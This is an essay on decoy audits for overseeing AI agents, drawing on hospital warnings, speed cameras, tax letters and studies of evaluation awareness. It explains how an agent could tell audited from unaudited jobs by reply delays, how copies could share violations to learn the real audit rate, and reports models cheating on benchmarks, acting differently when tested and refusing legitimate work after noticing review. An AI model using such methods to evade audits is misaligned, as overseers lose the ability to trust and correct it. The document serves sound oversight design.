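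These percentages can understate the problem, because the agent only has to find some jobs that are very unlikely to be under audit, not classify every job correctly. The last column of the next table shows how often an unaudited job would look safe enough to make a violation worth the risk, using the 10% audit rate from the running example.

| Replies of the same type | Correct guesses, if both types are equally common | Unaudited jobs with an apparent audit risk below 5% |
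|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 65% | 29% |
| 100 | 89% | 83% |

With ten replies, the agent guesses right only about two-thirds of the time, yet it could still gain by breaking the rules in more than a quarter of the unaudited jobs. If the 50-millisecond difference were halved, the agent would need four times as many replies for the same accuracy. Doubling the random variation would have the same effect, but it would also make some replies much slower.

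The agent can combine the replies only because it knows they share one type. With a fresh random draw for each action, the replies need not share a type, so the agent has only one reply to judge each action by and its accuracy is 55%. The average delay can still reveal which kinds of action the overseer audits most.

Fresh draws make reviewing harder. When the overseer in the running example audits ten whole jobs a day, the reviewer has to understand ten jobs. If it instead audits each of the 1,000 actions with a probability of 10%, the roughly 100 audited actions are spread over about 65 jobs, and the reviewer may have to read the earlier steps of each job to judge a single action. But fresh draws also raise the chance that a violation taking ten actions is audited at least once, from 10% to 65%.

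### Using one process for both

The design rule that follows from these examples is that decoys should come from the same process as real audits. An overseer can follow this rule more easily than TrackMeNot can, because TrackMeNot has to invent searches that nobody made, while an overseer attaches its decoys to things the agent really did. The overseer can use its usual method to choose more actions than it plans to review, then pick at random which ones to review and use the rest as decoys. This works even if a person chooses the actions by judgement and couldn't write down their criteria, as long as they choose before the random pick.

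The rule also applies to the delay. In the monitor that Zhu and colleagues built, a check took longer when the agent had read more. A decoy should therefore copy the delay of a recent real audit of a similar action with a similar amount of text, since an average over all audits would be too long for short audits and too short for long ones. Running the full check on every decoy would match the delay perfectly, but it would take as much compute as a real audit, so the overseer might as well use the verdict.

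## Hospital record audits that warn some users

The decoys described so far imitate real audits, so an observer who finds any difference can tell them apart. A hospital can avoid this problem by sending its decoys before anyone has decided what to audit. Hospitals give their staff broad access to patient records, because medical work is urgent and hard to predict, and look for misuse afterwards. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that also warns some users immediately that an audit may follow.

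The hospital's software raises an alert when an employee's access to a patient's record looks suspicious, for instance because the two have the same surname. Most alerts are false alarms, and there are far more alerts than the auditors can investigate. For each alert, the system randomly decides whether to show the user a message such as "Your access may be investigated. Would you like to proceed?" Users who see the message can continue or quit, while the others go straight to the record. At the end of each day, the auditors investigate a random selection of the alerts.

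A warning that no audit follows is a decoy. The audit selection is drawn only after the warning appears, so even a very observant user can't tell a decoy from a real warning when it appears. Users are told only that an audit may happen, which is true in both cases.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which supplied the study's data, already used warnings. In 2018 it announced that anyone opening the record of a celebrity or other public figure would see a pop-up and have to give a reason. Yan and colleagues object that such a policy doesn't determine when a warning or an audit would do the most good.

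### Four probabilities

Each alert can end in four ways, and the system sets the probability of each:

| | Audited later | Not audited |
|---|---|---|
| Warned | $p_1$ | $q_1$ (decoy) |
| Not warned | $p_0$ | $q_0$ |

The four add up to 1. The overall audit rate is $p_1 + p_0$, and a user who has just seen a warning faces an audit with probability $p_1/(p_1+q_1)$. An intruder who gains $g$ from an unaudited violation and loses $L$ from an audited one therefore withdraws after a warning if

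$$q_1\,g - p_1\,L \le 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \frac{p_1}{p_1+q_1} \ge \frac{g}{g+L}.$$

This is the same deterrence threshold as before, but now only the warned accesses have to meet it.

### Halving violations without extra audits

Suppose an intruder gains 1 from a violation if nobody audits it and loses 4 if somebody does. In this model, audits deter nobody if the audit rate is below a threshold of 20%. The hospital can audit only 10% of alerts, so without warnings the intruder's expected payoff from a violation is $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 4 = 0.5$, and the intruder goes ahead.

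Now suppose the hospital warns half of the users and audits only warned accesses, so that $p_1 = 0.10$, $q_1 = 0.40$, $p_0 = 0$ and $q_0 = 0.50$. A warned intruder faces an audit rate of $0.10/0.50 = 20\%$, which is just enough to deter them because a violation is then worth nothing. An unwarned intruder faces no audits and goes ahead. Violations fall by half, although the hospital audits no more than before.

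The hospital issues four decoy warnings for each real audit, the ratio of $L$ to $g$, so each additional audit would let it warn five more users. With the 5% threshold from the AI agent example, one audit could support 19 decoys. The overseer in that example doesn't need decoys because it already audits 10% of jobs, but an overseer that could audit only 2% could use warnings to deter 40% of violations.

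These gains come at the expense of catching intruders. If 100 intruders try their luck without warnings, the hospital catches ten and misses 90. With warnings, it catches none and misses 50. Let a missed violation cost the hospital $D$ and a caught one be worth $C$. Warnings are an improvement if

$$-0.5D > 0.1C - 0.9D, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad C < 4D.$$

Yan and colleagues expect conditions like this to hold often in practice, because a missed violation usually harms the organisation more than catching one benefits it, and getting caught usually hurts the intruder more than success would help.

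*Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games*, by Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, introduced the idea of warning an attacker selectively. In one version of their example, nine of 20 flights have an air marshal. An attacker gains 1 on an unprotected flight and loses 1 on a protected one, so attacking a random flight is worth $0.55 - 0.45 = 0.10$ on average, and the attacker goes ahead. If captains announce a marshal on all nine protected flights and on nine of the other 11, half of the flights with an announcement have a marshal on board. Attacking any of those 18 flights is then worth zero on average, so only the two flights without an announcement are worth attacking.

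With nine marshals, one fewer than needed to deter every attack, the announcements prevent 90% of attacks. But half of the announcements are false, so the scheme fails if an attacker can spot the marshal, a weakness the hospital's warnings don't have.

Xu and colleagues also show that signals don't help when one side's loss is exactly the other side's gain. They work because both sides would rather avoid a violation that is likely to be audited. The intruder does no worse under the scheme. In the hospital example, an intruder's expected gain is 0.5 with or without warnings, because the warnings replace the risk of punishment with a 50% chance of quitting with nothing. Warnings therefore don't make looking for an opportunity less attractive.

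### Spending the budget over a day

Real alerts arrive one at a time, and the hospital doesn't know in advance how many there will be. Yan and colleagues' system recalculates the probabilities at each alert, using the number of audits left and an estimate, based on previous days, of how many more alerts will come. This takes 0.06 seconds on a laptop.

After deciding whether to warn, the system deducts from the budget the probability that the access will be audited. In the example, a warned access uses a fifth of an audit and an unwarned one uses nothing, so a day with 100 alerts and 50 warnings commits the hospital to ten audits. If the system happens to warn too many users in the morning, it has less budget left and warns fewer in the afternoon.

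The system also has to divide the audits among types of alert. An intruder will choose the type with the best expected payoff, so the system spreads the audits to make the types about equally attractive. Yan and colleagues prove that the system then needs to warn users on only one type, the one the intruder would pick in their model. Warnings on other types would disturb honest users without preventing anything.

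Late in the day the system forecasts few further alerts, so it could use up its budget too early and have none left to audit a late intruder. Yan and colleagues therefore stop updating the forecast when it falls below a set level and use the one from the previous alert instead. This slows the use of the budget and leaves some for the last hours.

### Results on hospital logs

Yan and colleagues tested the system on the medical centre's logs from 56 working days in 2017, which contain about 10.75 million accesses. Four rules, alone or in combination, produced seven types of alert. With an expert's help, the researchers assigned gains and losses to an intruder, and the last column of the next table is derived from these values.

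| What the employee and patient share | Alerts per day | Audit rate needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Surname | 197 | 16.7% |
| Department | 29 | 15.1% |
| Neighbourhood (within half a mile) | 140 | 15.3% |
| Address | 11 | 19.4% |
| Surname and neighbourhood | 25 | 17.8% |
| Surname and address | 15 | 12.3% |
| Surname, address and neighbourhood | 43 | 11.8% |

The researchers assumed that the hospital could audit 30, 50 or 70 of these roughly 460 alerts a day. They ran the system on 15 test days, each time using the previous 41 working days to forecast the number of alerts. They compared it with two methods that give no warnings. One sets the audit rates at the end of the day, and the other recalculates them at every alert.

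The two methods without warnings did about equally well, so recalculating the rates achieved little by itself. Adding warnings reduced the hospital's expected loss from an intrusion in every setting. The reductions below are relative to recalculating without warnings. The "cost" is the hospital's loss when an honest user gives up after a warning, on a scale where the loss from a missed intrusion is between 400 and 2,000. The "reserve" is the part of the budget kept for investigating people who repeatedly quit and try again.

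| Audits per day | Cost 1, reserve 1% | Cost 10, reserve 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16% | 3% |
| 50 | 47% | 31% |
| 70 | 77% | 62% |

With 50 audits and the more favourable assumptions, the expected loss fell from about 351 to 186. Both figures are calculated for a hypothetical intruder, so they don't show that actual snooping fell. The number and timing of the alerts came from real logs, and the rest of the calculation depends on the assigned payoffs and the assumption that the intruder always makes the most profitable choice.

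Warnings also help most when the hospital already does almost enough audits to deter the intruder without them. That takes about 72 audits a day, found by multiplying the daily number of alerts of each type by the audit rate that type requires and adding up the results. A hospital that does 70 audits a day could therefore gain more from two or three extra audits than from warnings. One that does 30 would have to more than double its auditing to reach the threshold, but warnings reduce its expected loss by 16% at most.

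A quick preliminary check can also stretch a small audit budget. In *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games*, Liu and Shen model an auditor who first looks for clues and then audits every case where one is found. Their experiments suggest that even a few such checks help considerably.

In the earlier example with ten audits for 100 alerts, suppose a quick check finds a clue in half of all violations and in 5% of honest accesses. If the hospital checks 30 alerts at random, audits those with clues and spreads its remaining audits over the rest, a violation has about a 22% chance of being audited. This is above the 20% threshold, so it would deter all violations instead of half. The result depends on made-up accuracy figures for the check, but it shows that decoys should be compared with better targeting as well as with more audits.

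### The cost to honest users

In three months of the medical centre's logs, 18.6% of users who received a warning gave up on opening the record. Yan and colleagues treat all these users as honest because real intrusions are extremely rare, though a few may have been about to snoop. If half of the 197 daily surname alerts led to a warning, about 18 people a day would give up, and some of them might have needed the record to treat a patient.

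Yan and colleagues acknowledge that no measure of this loss is perfect, so they tried values of 1, 5 and 10. The choice matters because the model assumes at most one intruder a day, and nearly everyone who sees a warning is honest. With 197 surname alerts still to come and a missed intrusion counted as a loss of 400, the formulas imply that warnings on those alerts stop being worthwhile when each lost look-up counts as a loss of more than about 9. The warnings can become worthwhile again later in the day, when fewer alerts remain.

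The hospital could also teach its staff that a warning is not an accusation. With 50 audits and a cost of 5, cutting the share of users who quit by 90% reduced the expected loss from 209 to 181. An AI agent might also abandon legitimate work after a warning, and its overseer would have to measure how often this happened.

### What the intruder has to believe

The halving in the example depends on the intruder having only one opportunity. Because unwarned accesses are never audited in the example, an intruder who quits after each warning and tries again will get through safely after two attempts on average. Yan and colleagues reply that quitting reveals who the intruder is. The hospital can use its reserved audits on people who quit repeatedly, and can keep auditing someone at the higher rate after a warning. This is plausible for an employee with a personal login, but an AI agent with many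 jobs could wait for an action that draws no warning.

The intruder must also believe the announced policy, and the auditors must keep to it even though it catches few intruders. They spend every audit on warned accesses, where a rational intruder has already withdrawn, while all the remaining violations happen among unwarned accesses. Auditors judged by the number of intruders they catch would be tempted to audit the unwarned accesses instead. If they did so regularly, the audit rate after a warning would fall below 20%, and intruders who noticed would start to ignore the warnings.

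The results of these audits are also misleading, because the auditors would find no violations even if half of all intruders were succeeding. Moving one of the ten audits to the unwarned accesses would give the hospital some chance of detecting the successful violations. But the other nine could support only 45 warnings, so five more of every 100 attempted violations would go ahead.

The scheme also leaves no margin for error. If the intruder's penalty for getting caught is really 3 instead of 4, the threshold is 25%, and an audit rate of 20% after a warning deters nobody. The hospital could guard against this mistake by warning 40% of users instead of 50%, which would raise the audit rate after a warning to 25% but reduce violations by only 40%.

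Laboratory experiments suggest that some margin is necessary. Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, had people play an employee who tries to hack one of six computers, two of which are monitored. The players could see the possible gains and losses and how often each computer was monitored. After a player chose a computer, the game always showed a warning if that computer was monitored, and showed one about half the time if it wasn't. The designers set the rate of false warnings so that attacking after a warning was worth zero on average.

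In theory, every player should have withdrawn after a warning. The warnings reduced attacks compared with a version that gave none, but by less than the theory predicts. An earlier paper, *Towards Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2019), also reports that people attacked far more often than perfectly rational players would. This isn't very surprising, because a player who ignored a warning lost nothing on average. A hospital should therefore warn fewer users than the formula allows. Field trials of warnings to drivers and taxpayers provide evidence from outside the laboratory.

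### A follow-up and its limits

Chen, Hu and Jiang (2022), in *Strategic Signaling for Utility Control in Audit Games*, criticize this line of research for assuming that the defender has perfect information about the attacker, and for concentrating on the defender's payoff without trying to limit the attacker's. The first criticism is fair, and Yan and colleagues list their assumption of a perfectly rational intruder with fixed payoffs as a limitation. The second is partly fair, because the warnings Yan and colleagues propose don't change the intruder's expected gain.

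Chen and colleagues propose a repeated game in which the defender bases each decision to warn and audit on the previous round's outcome. They use a *zero-determinant strategy*, a method from research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The defender chooses its probabilities so that the two sides' long-run average payoffs stay in a fixed linear relationship, whatever the attacker does. In simulations of 50 rounds, this strategy kept the attacker's payoff lower than other well-known strategies did, except when the attacker never attacked.

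However, Chen and colleagues' criticisms are more useful than their remedy, at least for deterrence. The default settings give the attacker 10 for a successful attack and take away only 5 if the defender audits it. The attacker still gains at least 5 when an audit is certain, so no warning could deter a rational attacker. The simulations also use no hospital data, and Chen and colleagues leave open what happens if the attacker adopts a zero-determinant strategy too.

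Neither study concerns AI, and warnings raise a further problem for an AI system in training. In the halving example, a violation after a warning brings no gain on average, while a violation without one always succeeds. Training on those outcomes would teach the system to treat the absence of a warning as permission to commit violations. If the overseer later removed the warnings and relied on hidden audits, the system might commit violations in every job until enough audits had trained it not to.

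## Empty speed-camera housings and tax audit letters

Police in several countries have installed more speed-camera housings than cameras, and they move the cameras between them. An empty housing is a decoy audit because it looks the same from the road as a working one, and either could hold a camera next month. Studies of drivers, and of firms that receive tax audit letters, show how people respond to such signals when their own money is at stake.

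### Many housings, few cameras

In spring 1996, British police had 102 cameras for about 700 speed and red-light sites, according to *Safety Cameras in Great Britain*. Israel's police planned to rotate 100 cameras among 180 poles, as Globes' *Cameras reduce accidents* reports. *Privatisation du contrôle routier et multiplication des radars mobiles*, the French government's March 2021 answer to a written question from the deputy Bruno Bilde, describes a plan for groups of five cabins that share one radar. The government had postponed the empty cabins because vandals had destroyed a quarter of the country's fixed radars and it needed the new radars to replace them.

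| Programme | Working cameras | Housings or sites | Share live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1996 | 102 | about 700 | 15% |
| France, planned for 2021 | 1 per group | 5 per group | 20% |
| Israel, planned | 100 | 180 | 56% |

Leaving some camera housings empty can save a lot of money. Ben-Gedalyahu's *Counting the cost of traffic cameras* puts the operating fee in Israel at 400,000 shekels per camera per year. At that rate, putting cameras on only 100 of 180 poles would cut the annual fee from 72 million shekels to 40 million. That saves 32 million a year, less the cost of maintaining the poles and moving the cameras.

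The best available result for a programme that rotates cameras among housings comes from Britain, where Hooke, Knox and Portas (1996) found that accidents fell by 28% at speed-camera sites. If those sites shared cameras as the national totals suggest, most of their housings were empty most of the time. But the 28% covers working and empty housings together. Some of the fall may also be chance, because police tend to choose sites after an unusually bad run of accidents, and the next few years would probably have been better anyway.

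No published evaluation appears to compare working housings with empty ones on similar roads. Most evidence on empty housings comes from places that stopped enforcement at every camera.

### When drivers know that the cameras are off

On 1 August 2010, after a cut in its road safety grant, Oxfordshire switched off all 72 of its fixed cameras and left the housings standing. The national press reported the decision widely. At four sites, the radar inside the housings kept running and counted vehicles above the old enforcement threshold (35 mph on a 30 mph road). Safer Roads (Berkshire)'s *Oxfordshire speed camera switch-off* (2010) reports that, on its most conservative analysis, offending increased 2.9 to 4 times within about a month.

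The housings looked the same in August as in July, so the most likely reason for the change is that drivers had heard the news. A few may have noticed that they could speed without a flash or a ticket, but that is unlikely to explain such a large increase so soon. The data cover only a few sites over a short period, and the counters did not record average speeds.

The change in accidents was much less clear. Full Fact's *Speed cameras* cites police figures showing 83 people injured in 62 accidents at Oxfordshire's fixed-camera sites in the six months after the switch-off, compared with 68 people injured in 60 accidents in the same months a year earlier. With numbers this small, the 15 extra injuries could easily be due to chance.

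A larger comparison comes from Israel, where prosecutors froze speeding tickets from cameras after tests at the Technion, a technical university, cast doubt on the equipment. Israel National News reports that the cameras stayed in place and kept filming. Factor, Haviv and Keren (2023), in *Enforcement and behavior*, compared casualties in fatal and severe crashes less than 1 km from a camera with those more than 5 km away. There were 22% fewer casualties near the cameras before the freeze, and the difference disappeared afterwards.

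Roads near cameras differ from other roads in many ways, so the 22% alone is weak evidence. The change after the freeze is stronger evidence, because the cameras had not moved and only enforcement had stopped. Drivers could have learned of the freeze from television news, but Factor and colleagues' comparison can't separate the effect of that news from that of tickets no longer arriving. The Jerusalem Post's *Speed cameras to return to service after year of testing* reports that police announced the cameras would return to service after 13 months.

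Northamptonshire switched off its cameras in 2011 and told local drivers, yet a comparison of the four years before and after found no significant change in collisions relative to the rest of the county. This at first seems to contradict both cases, but in Road Safety GB's *Cameras may have ‘deterrence effect’ even when switched off* (2016), Richard Owen, who wrote the study, suggests that fixed cameras deter drivers whether or not anyone operates them.

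The numbers are too small to support that. Casualties fell by 21% at the camera sites, from 90 to 71, and by 29% on the county's other roads. The camera sites had about 11% more casualties than the county trend would predict. By a rough calculation from these totals, the 95% margin of error runs from about 20% fewer casualties than predicted to about 50% more. Losing a 22% reduction like Israel's would raise casualties by 28%, which is well within that range. Owen also had no data on speeds, which changed sharply in Oxfordshire.

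### Hidden cameras in New Zealand

A visible housing also shows drivers where they don't need to slow down. Marciano (2015) describes the "kangaroo effect", in which drivers brake for a camera and then speed up to recover the lost time. In two earlier studies, average speed was the same 500 metres after the camera as 500 metres before it. These drivers resemble the AI agent that behaves well in slow jobs and breaks rules in fast ones. Extra housings only lengthen the stretches of road where these drivers slow down.

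Corbett and Simon (1999), in *The effects of speed cameras*, surveyed 6,879 British drivers between 1993 and 1996 and sorted them into four types. "Conformers" already kept to the limit, the "deterred" slowed down because of the cameras, "manipulators" slowed down only near them, and "defiers" kept driving well above the limit. Manipulators tended to be the youngest and had the highest accident rate. They thought they knew where the cameras were and how to drive past without getting caught. Corbett and Simon recommended making the cameras less visible, partly because some manipulators and defiers reported driving more cautiously on roads they knew less well.

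New Zealand tested this idea on a large scale. Its police had used clearly visible mobile cameras since 1993, in signed areas that mostly had a record of speed-related crashes. In mid-1997, one of the four police regions began hiding its cameras on roads with a 100 km/h limit and publicised the change, while the rest of the country kept its cameras generally visible. Keall, Povey and Frith evaluated the first year of the change in *The relative effectiveness of a hidden versus a visible speed camera programme*. Speeds, crashes and casualties fell relative to the rest of the country, both in the signed areas and on 100 km/h roads generally.

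The improvement outside the signed areas is the most relevant result for audits. A hidden camera resembles a silent audit, because a driver who sees no camera can't conclude that there isn't one. Publicity makes drivers aware of hidden cameras without revealing where they are.

The hidden cameras came with publicity, however, so the evaluation measures the combined effect of both. A politician who opposed hidden cameras claimed in a press release, Scoop's *Poll-driven speed camera policy won't work*, that local police had introduced a special road safety team at the same time. If so, the team would also have reduced speeding. Because the trial covered only one region, any other local change could have had the same effect.

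Other evidence on hidden cameras is less favourable. College of Policing's *Speed cameras* reports a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. It found no evidence that hidden and visible cameras differ in their effect on speeding or collisions. If most of those studies measured traffic close to the cameras, they would have missed the main advantage of hiding them, which is the effect on traffic elsewhere. The New Zealand trial supports hidden cameras but is not enough to settle the question.

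### Letters to Uruguayan firms

The camera studies compare places or periods that may differ in other ways. A tax authority can avoid this problem by choosing at random what to tell each firm. In *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2023) worked with Uruguay's tax authority to randomly vary the letters it sent to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms, which together paid more than $200 million in taxes a year.

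They wanted to test a standard theory of tax evasion that Allingham and Sandmo published in 1972, in which a firm weighs the tax it could save against the risk and cost of an audit. In the simplest version, a firm that hides one dollar of tax gains a dollar if it isn't audited. If it is audited, it pays the dollar plus a penalty of $\theta$ dollars, so the deterrence threshold is $1/(1+\theta)$. The threshold is 50% if the penalty equals the tax evaded, and 67% if the penalty is half that. Firms that dislike risk would comply at lower audit rates, but their choices should still depend on the probability of an audit.

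The letters gave firms truthful information about matters such as the probability of an audit. If the theory were right, firms that had underestimated the risk would have paid more tax after getting the letter, and firms that had overestimated it would have paid less. Bergolo and colleagues used a survey to measure how the letters changed firms' beliefs about audits, and tax records to measure what the firms then paid.

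Information about audits significantly affected compliance, but firms did not respond to the probabilities as the theory predicts. Bergolo and colleagues, who compare audits to scarecrows, suggest that the messages caused fear and led to *probability neglect*, a tendency to react to a threat with little regard for its likelihood. If they are right, a letter works mainly by reminding a firm that audits exist, and the exact probability it states matters much less.

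Because the letters varied at random, the experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than any of the camera studies. But it did not test decoys, since the letters were truthful and came from an authority that does audit firms. The results therefore don't show that an authority without auditors could collect as much tax by sending threatening letters.

### Deterrence through misjudged risk

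People respond to the risk they believe they face. When they overestimate it, a decoy can deter them even if the real audit rate is below the deterrence threshold.

Eastleigh, a town in southern England, may be an example. The authorities there put up camera warning signs without installing any cameras, and Corbett and Simon surveyed drivers before the signs went up, then two and six months later. Drivers reported a substantial drop in speed, most of which lasted the full six months. By then, more than half of those who had been driving fast enough to slow down said they had. Self-reported speeds are weak evidence, and enforcement signs and red-light camera housings in a nearby city made the threat more believable. Even so, signs that carried no immediate risk of a ticket seem to have deterred many drivers for months.

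A mistaken belief can last because people who act on it never test it. Suppose drivers believe that 10% of housings contain a working camera when only 1% do. If they were right, a driver would have less than a 5% chance of speeding past 29 randomly chosen housings without getting caught, so a driver who managed it would have good reason to doubt the 10% figure. But someone who slows down at every housing never gets that evidence, and drivers rarely share what they have learned.

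An AI agent may be able to learn faster. If 29 copies each committed one small violation and shared the results, they could gather the same evidence in a single round. Once they knew the real risk was only 1%, it would no longer deter them, because the running example puts the threshold at 5%. An agent that estimated the rate correctly from the start wouldn't give the overseer any extra deterrence, even temporarily. The overseer should therefore set the real audit rate high enough to deter an agent that knows it, and not rely on any extra caution.

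### A bluff and an announced mixture

A *bluff* depends on people believing there are more real inspections than there are. In an *announced mixture*, the authority publishes what share of inspections are real and keeps secret only which ones. Corbett and Simon come close to recommending a bluff when they suggest that police keep using mobile cameras, even if fewer than their publicity implies. The French plan is an announced mixture, since the government told parliament that only one cabin in five would hold a radar.

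In Oxfordshire, a single round of news reports changed what drivers believed about all 72 sites, which shows how quickly housings can lose their effect once drivers know that none is live. But this is weak evidence about schemes in which drivers know that some housings are live. The evidence from Israel before the freeze is more encouraging, because the police had spoken openly about rotating cameras and casualties were still lower near them. Factor and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the rotation, so this is only suggestive.

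If the share of live inspections is announced, that share has to meet the deterrence threshold. At a threshold of 5%, one live cabin in five is more than enough. However, The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, reported that only one in 100 of the planned cabins would hold a camera. Drivers who cared only about the expected penalty would ignore the cabins if they knew this. The cabins would deter them only if they believed the share was high enough, and publishing the figure would correct that belief.

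Even with one live cabin in five, the camera has to move often enough. Suppose that a live camera flashes at speeding drivers. A commuter who speeds past a cabin and sees no flash knows that it is empty for now. If the camera moves to another cabin at random about once a month, the risk at the same cabin the next day is only

$$\frac{1}{30}\times\frac{1}{4} \approx 0.8\%.$$

The cabin has a 20% chance of being live, so with $L = 19g$ the first test has an expected value of $0.8g - 0.2 \times 19g = -3g$. But each later pass gains about $0.8g$ if the cabin was empty, which makes up for the expected loss after about five more passes. To keep the next day's risk at 5%, the police would have to move the camera every five days on average. An overseer can avoid this problem by making a fresh draw for each AI job.

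## Whether AI models can tell a decoy audit from a real one

No published study appears to have asked an AI model to tell decoy audits from real ones. The nearest evidence concerns *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that can recognise a test might also be able to recognise a decoy audit. Developers measure evaluation awareness because test results are a poor guide to real use if a model behaves differently when tested.

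### Asking, reading and probing

The simplest way to test whether a model can tell tests from real use is to show it the record of a conversation or of an agent's work and ask which it came from. Researchers often summarise the answers as an *AUROC*, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. Unlike the F1 score used for website classifiers, AUROC doesn't depend on how common tests are.

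Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They asked nine leading models about 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a simple human baseline. On agent transcripts, the top model score was 0.95.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. They also found two flaws in the earlier method. Needham and colleagues had chosen their five questions to suit one model, GPT-4.1, and a fixed set like this can understate another model's score by up to 0.08. The scores also depended on which AI model had written the real-use transcripts. Every judge found those by Claude Opus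 4.5 the most natural, so a judge may partly be reacting to an AI's style. A test of decoy audits would need to take real audits and decoys from the same agent to avoid this problem.

Direct questions measure what a model can recognise once somebody raises the subject. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what the model would notice unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

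Researchers can also read a model's written reasoning and count how often it remarks, unprompted, that the situation may be a test. This count is a lower limit on how often the model suspects a test, since it can do so without writing it down.

The remaining method looks at a model's internal states. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, applied it to six models whose internal workings are open to inspection. At each layer, a model represents the text it is reading as a long list of numbers, its *activations*. The researchers used 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user ($x_i^+$) and the other to an evaluator ($x_i^-$). With $a(x)$ for the activations at the last word of prompt $x$, the average difference is

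$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big(a(x_i^+) - a(x_i^-)\big).$$

The score of a new prompt is $a(x)\cdot v/\lVert v\rVert$, and a lower score means the model's internal state is more test-like. This score separated real users' prompts from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. Picking the best layer inflates the result, and the test questions all came from one benchmark, so the score may partly reflect that benchmark's style.

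For each of these models, at least 93.9% of answers showed no sign of suspicion, and the internal score barely predicted which answers did. An overseer who only searches an agent's reasoning for remarks about audits could therefore miss much of what the agent has noticed.

### Awareness that nobody trained for

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The paper compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental training run. The early version's reasoning mentioned alignment testing in 2% of alignment tests, and the late version's did so in 20.6%.

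OpenAI's follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), explains that this run was part of o3's training. It took place before any safety training and contained no alignment tests, so the model had picked up the habit while learning to solve ordinary problems. This suspicion never appeared in tests of the model's abilities, which suggests that it wasn't simply labelling everything an alignment test. Apollo's director, Hobbhahn, adds in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that awareness of being tested also rose during brief safety training, even though the researchers had removed the examples that mentioned tests.

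OpenAI uses the word *metagaming* for any reasoning about grading or oversight that goes outside the task's scenario. This includes deciding to follow a rule because a monitor might catch a violation, which is close to how an agent would reason about audits. In one test that tempts a model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of the experimental run and o3's release, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

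Metagaming is rare in real use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of its own staff's conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT replies. But most of those users probably gave the model no reason to think about oversight, whereas a decoy audit shows the agent signs of a review.

Developers publish *system cards*, reports on the testing of each new model. In its 2026 cards, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats models' awareness of being tested as a growing concern. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic judged that hints of this awareness had "only modest behavioral effects". It calls the rates of awareness in Claude Mythos 5, released in June, "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness significantly more often than earlier models.

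The newest figure comes from the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted and criticised in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with tools for reading internal states reviewed each test transcript, and a judge scored the findings. In 43% of transcripts, the internal states linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures leave out cases where the model noticed the test but did not act on it, so they are not recognition rates. cheema objects that the card gives little indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

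Neo Research also found test awareness in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). But the trend is not uniform. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests for the British government's AI Security Institute in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned first, compared with 36.3% for the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a new model voiced test awareness about as often in safety tests as on real users' prompts, except in tests where the user tries to break the model's rules.

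### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising an audit matters only if the agent then acts differently. Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's reasoning partway through a test. The model acted covertly against its instructions more often after they removed remarks about a possible test, and less often after they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none. Neither edit changed the behaviour completely, so awareness was one cause among several.

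Telling a model about the test can have a similar effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick, "very tentative" experiment in which two Anthropic models were given a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. Adding one line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on almost none of the other planted temptations, but it exploited an accidental flaw in an ordinary coding benchmark.

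A larger comparison found the opposite gap. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared six OpenAI models in a test of whether they respect warnings and in roughly similar situations in real use of Codex. The models voiced awareness of being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones, but they respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test.

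Success depended on what the model thought the test was for. When it guessed correctly, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When it thought the test measured resistance to malicious planted instructions, it succeeded in only 22.8%, presumably because it thought it was supposed to ignore the warning. An agent that notices a review may likewise change its behaviour in ways the overseer doesn't want, such as refusing legitimate work.

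These experiments concern tests, not the monitoring of an agent's ordinary work. On monitoring, *Opening the Box Changes the Cat* (Jalilifard, Raimundo and Rocha, 2026) reports that models occasionally inferred from indirect cues that someone was watching them.

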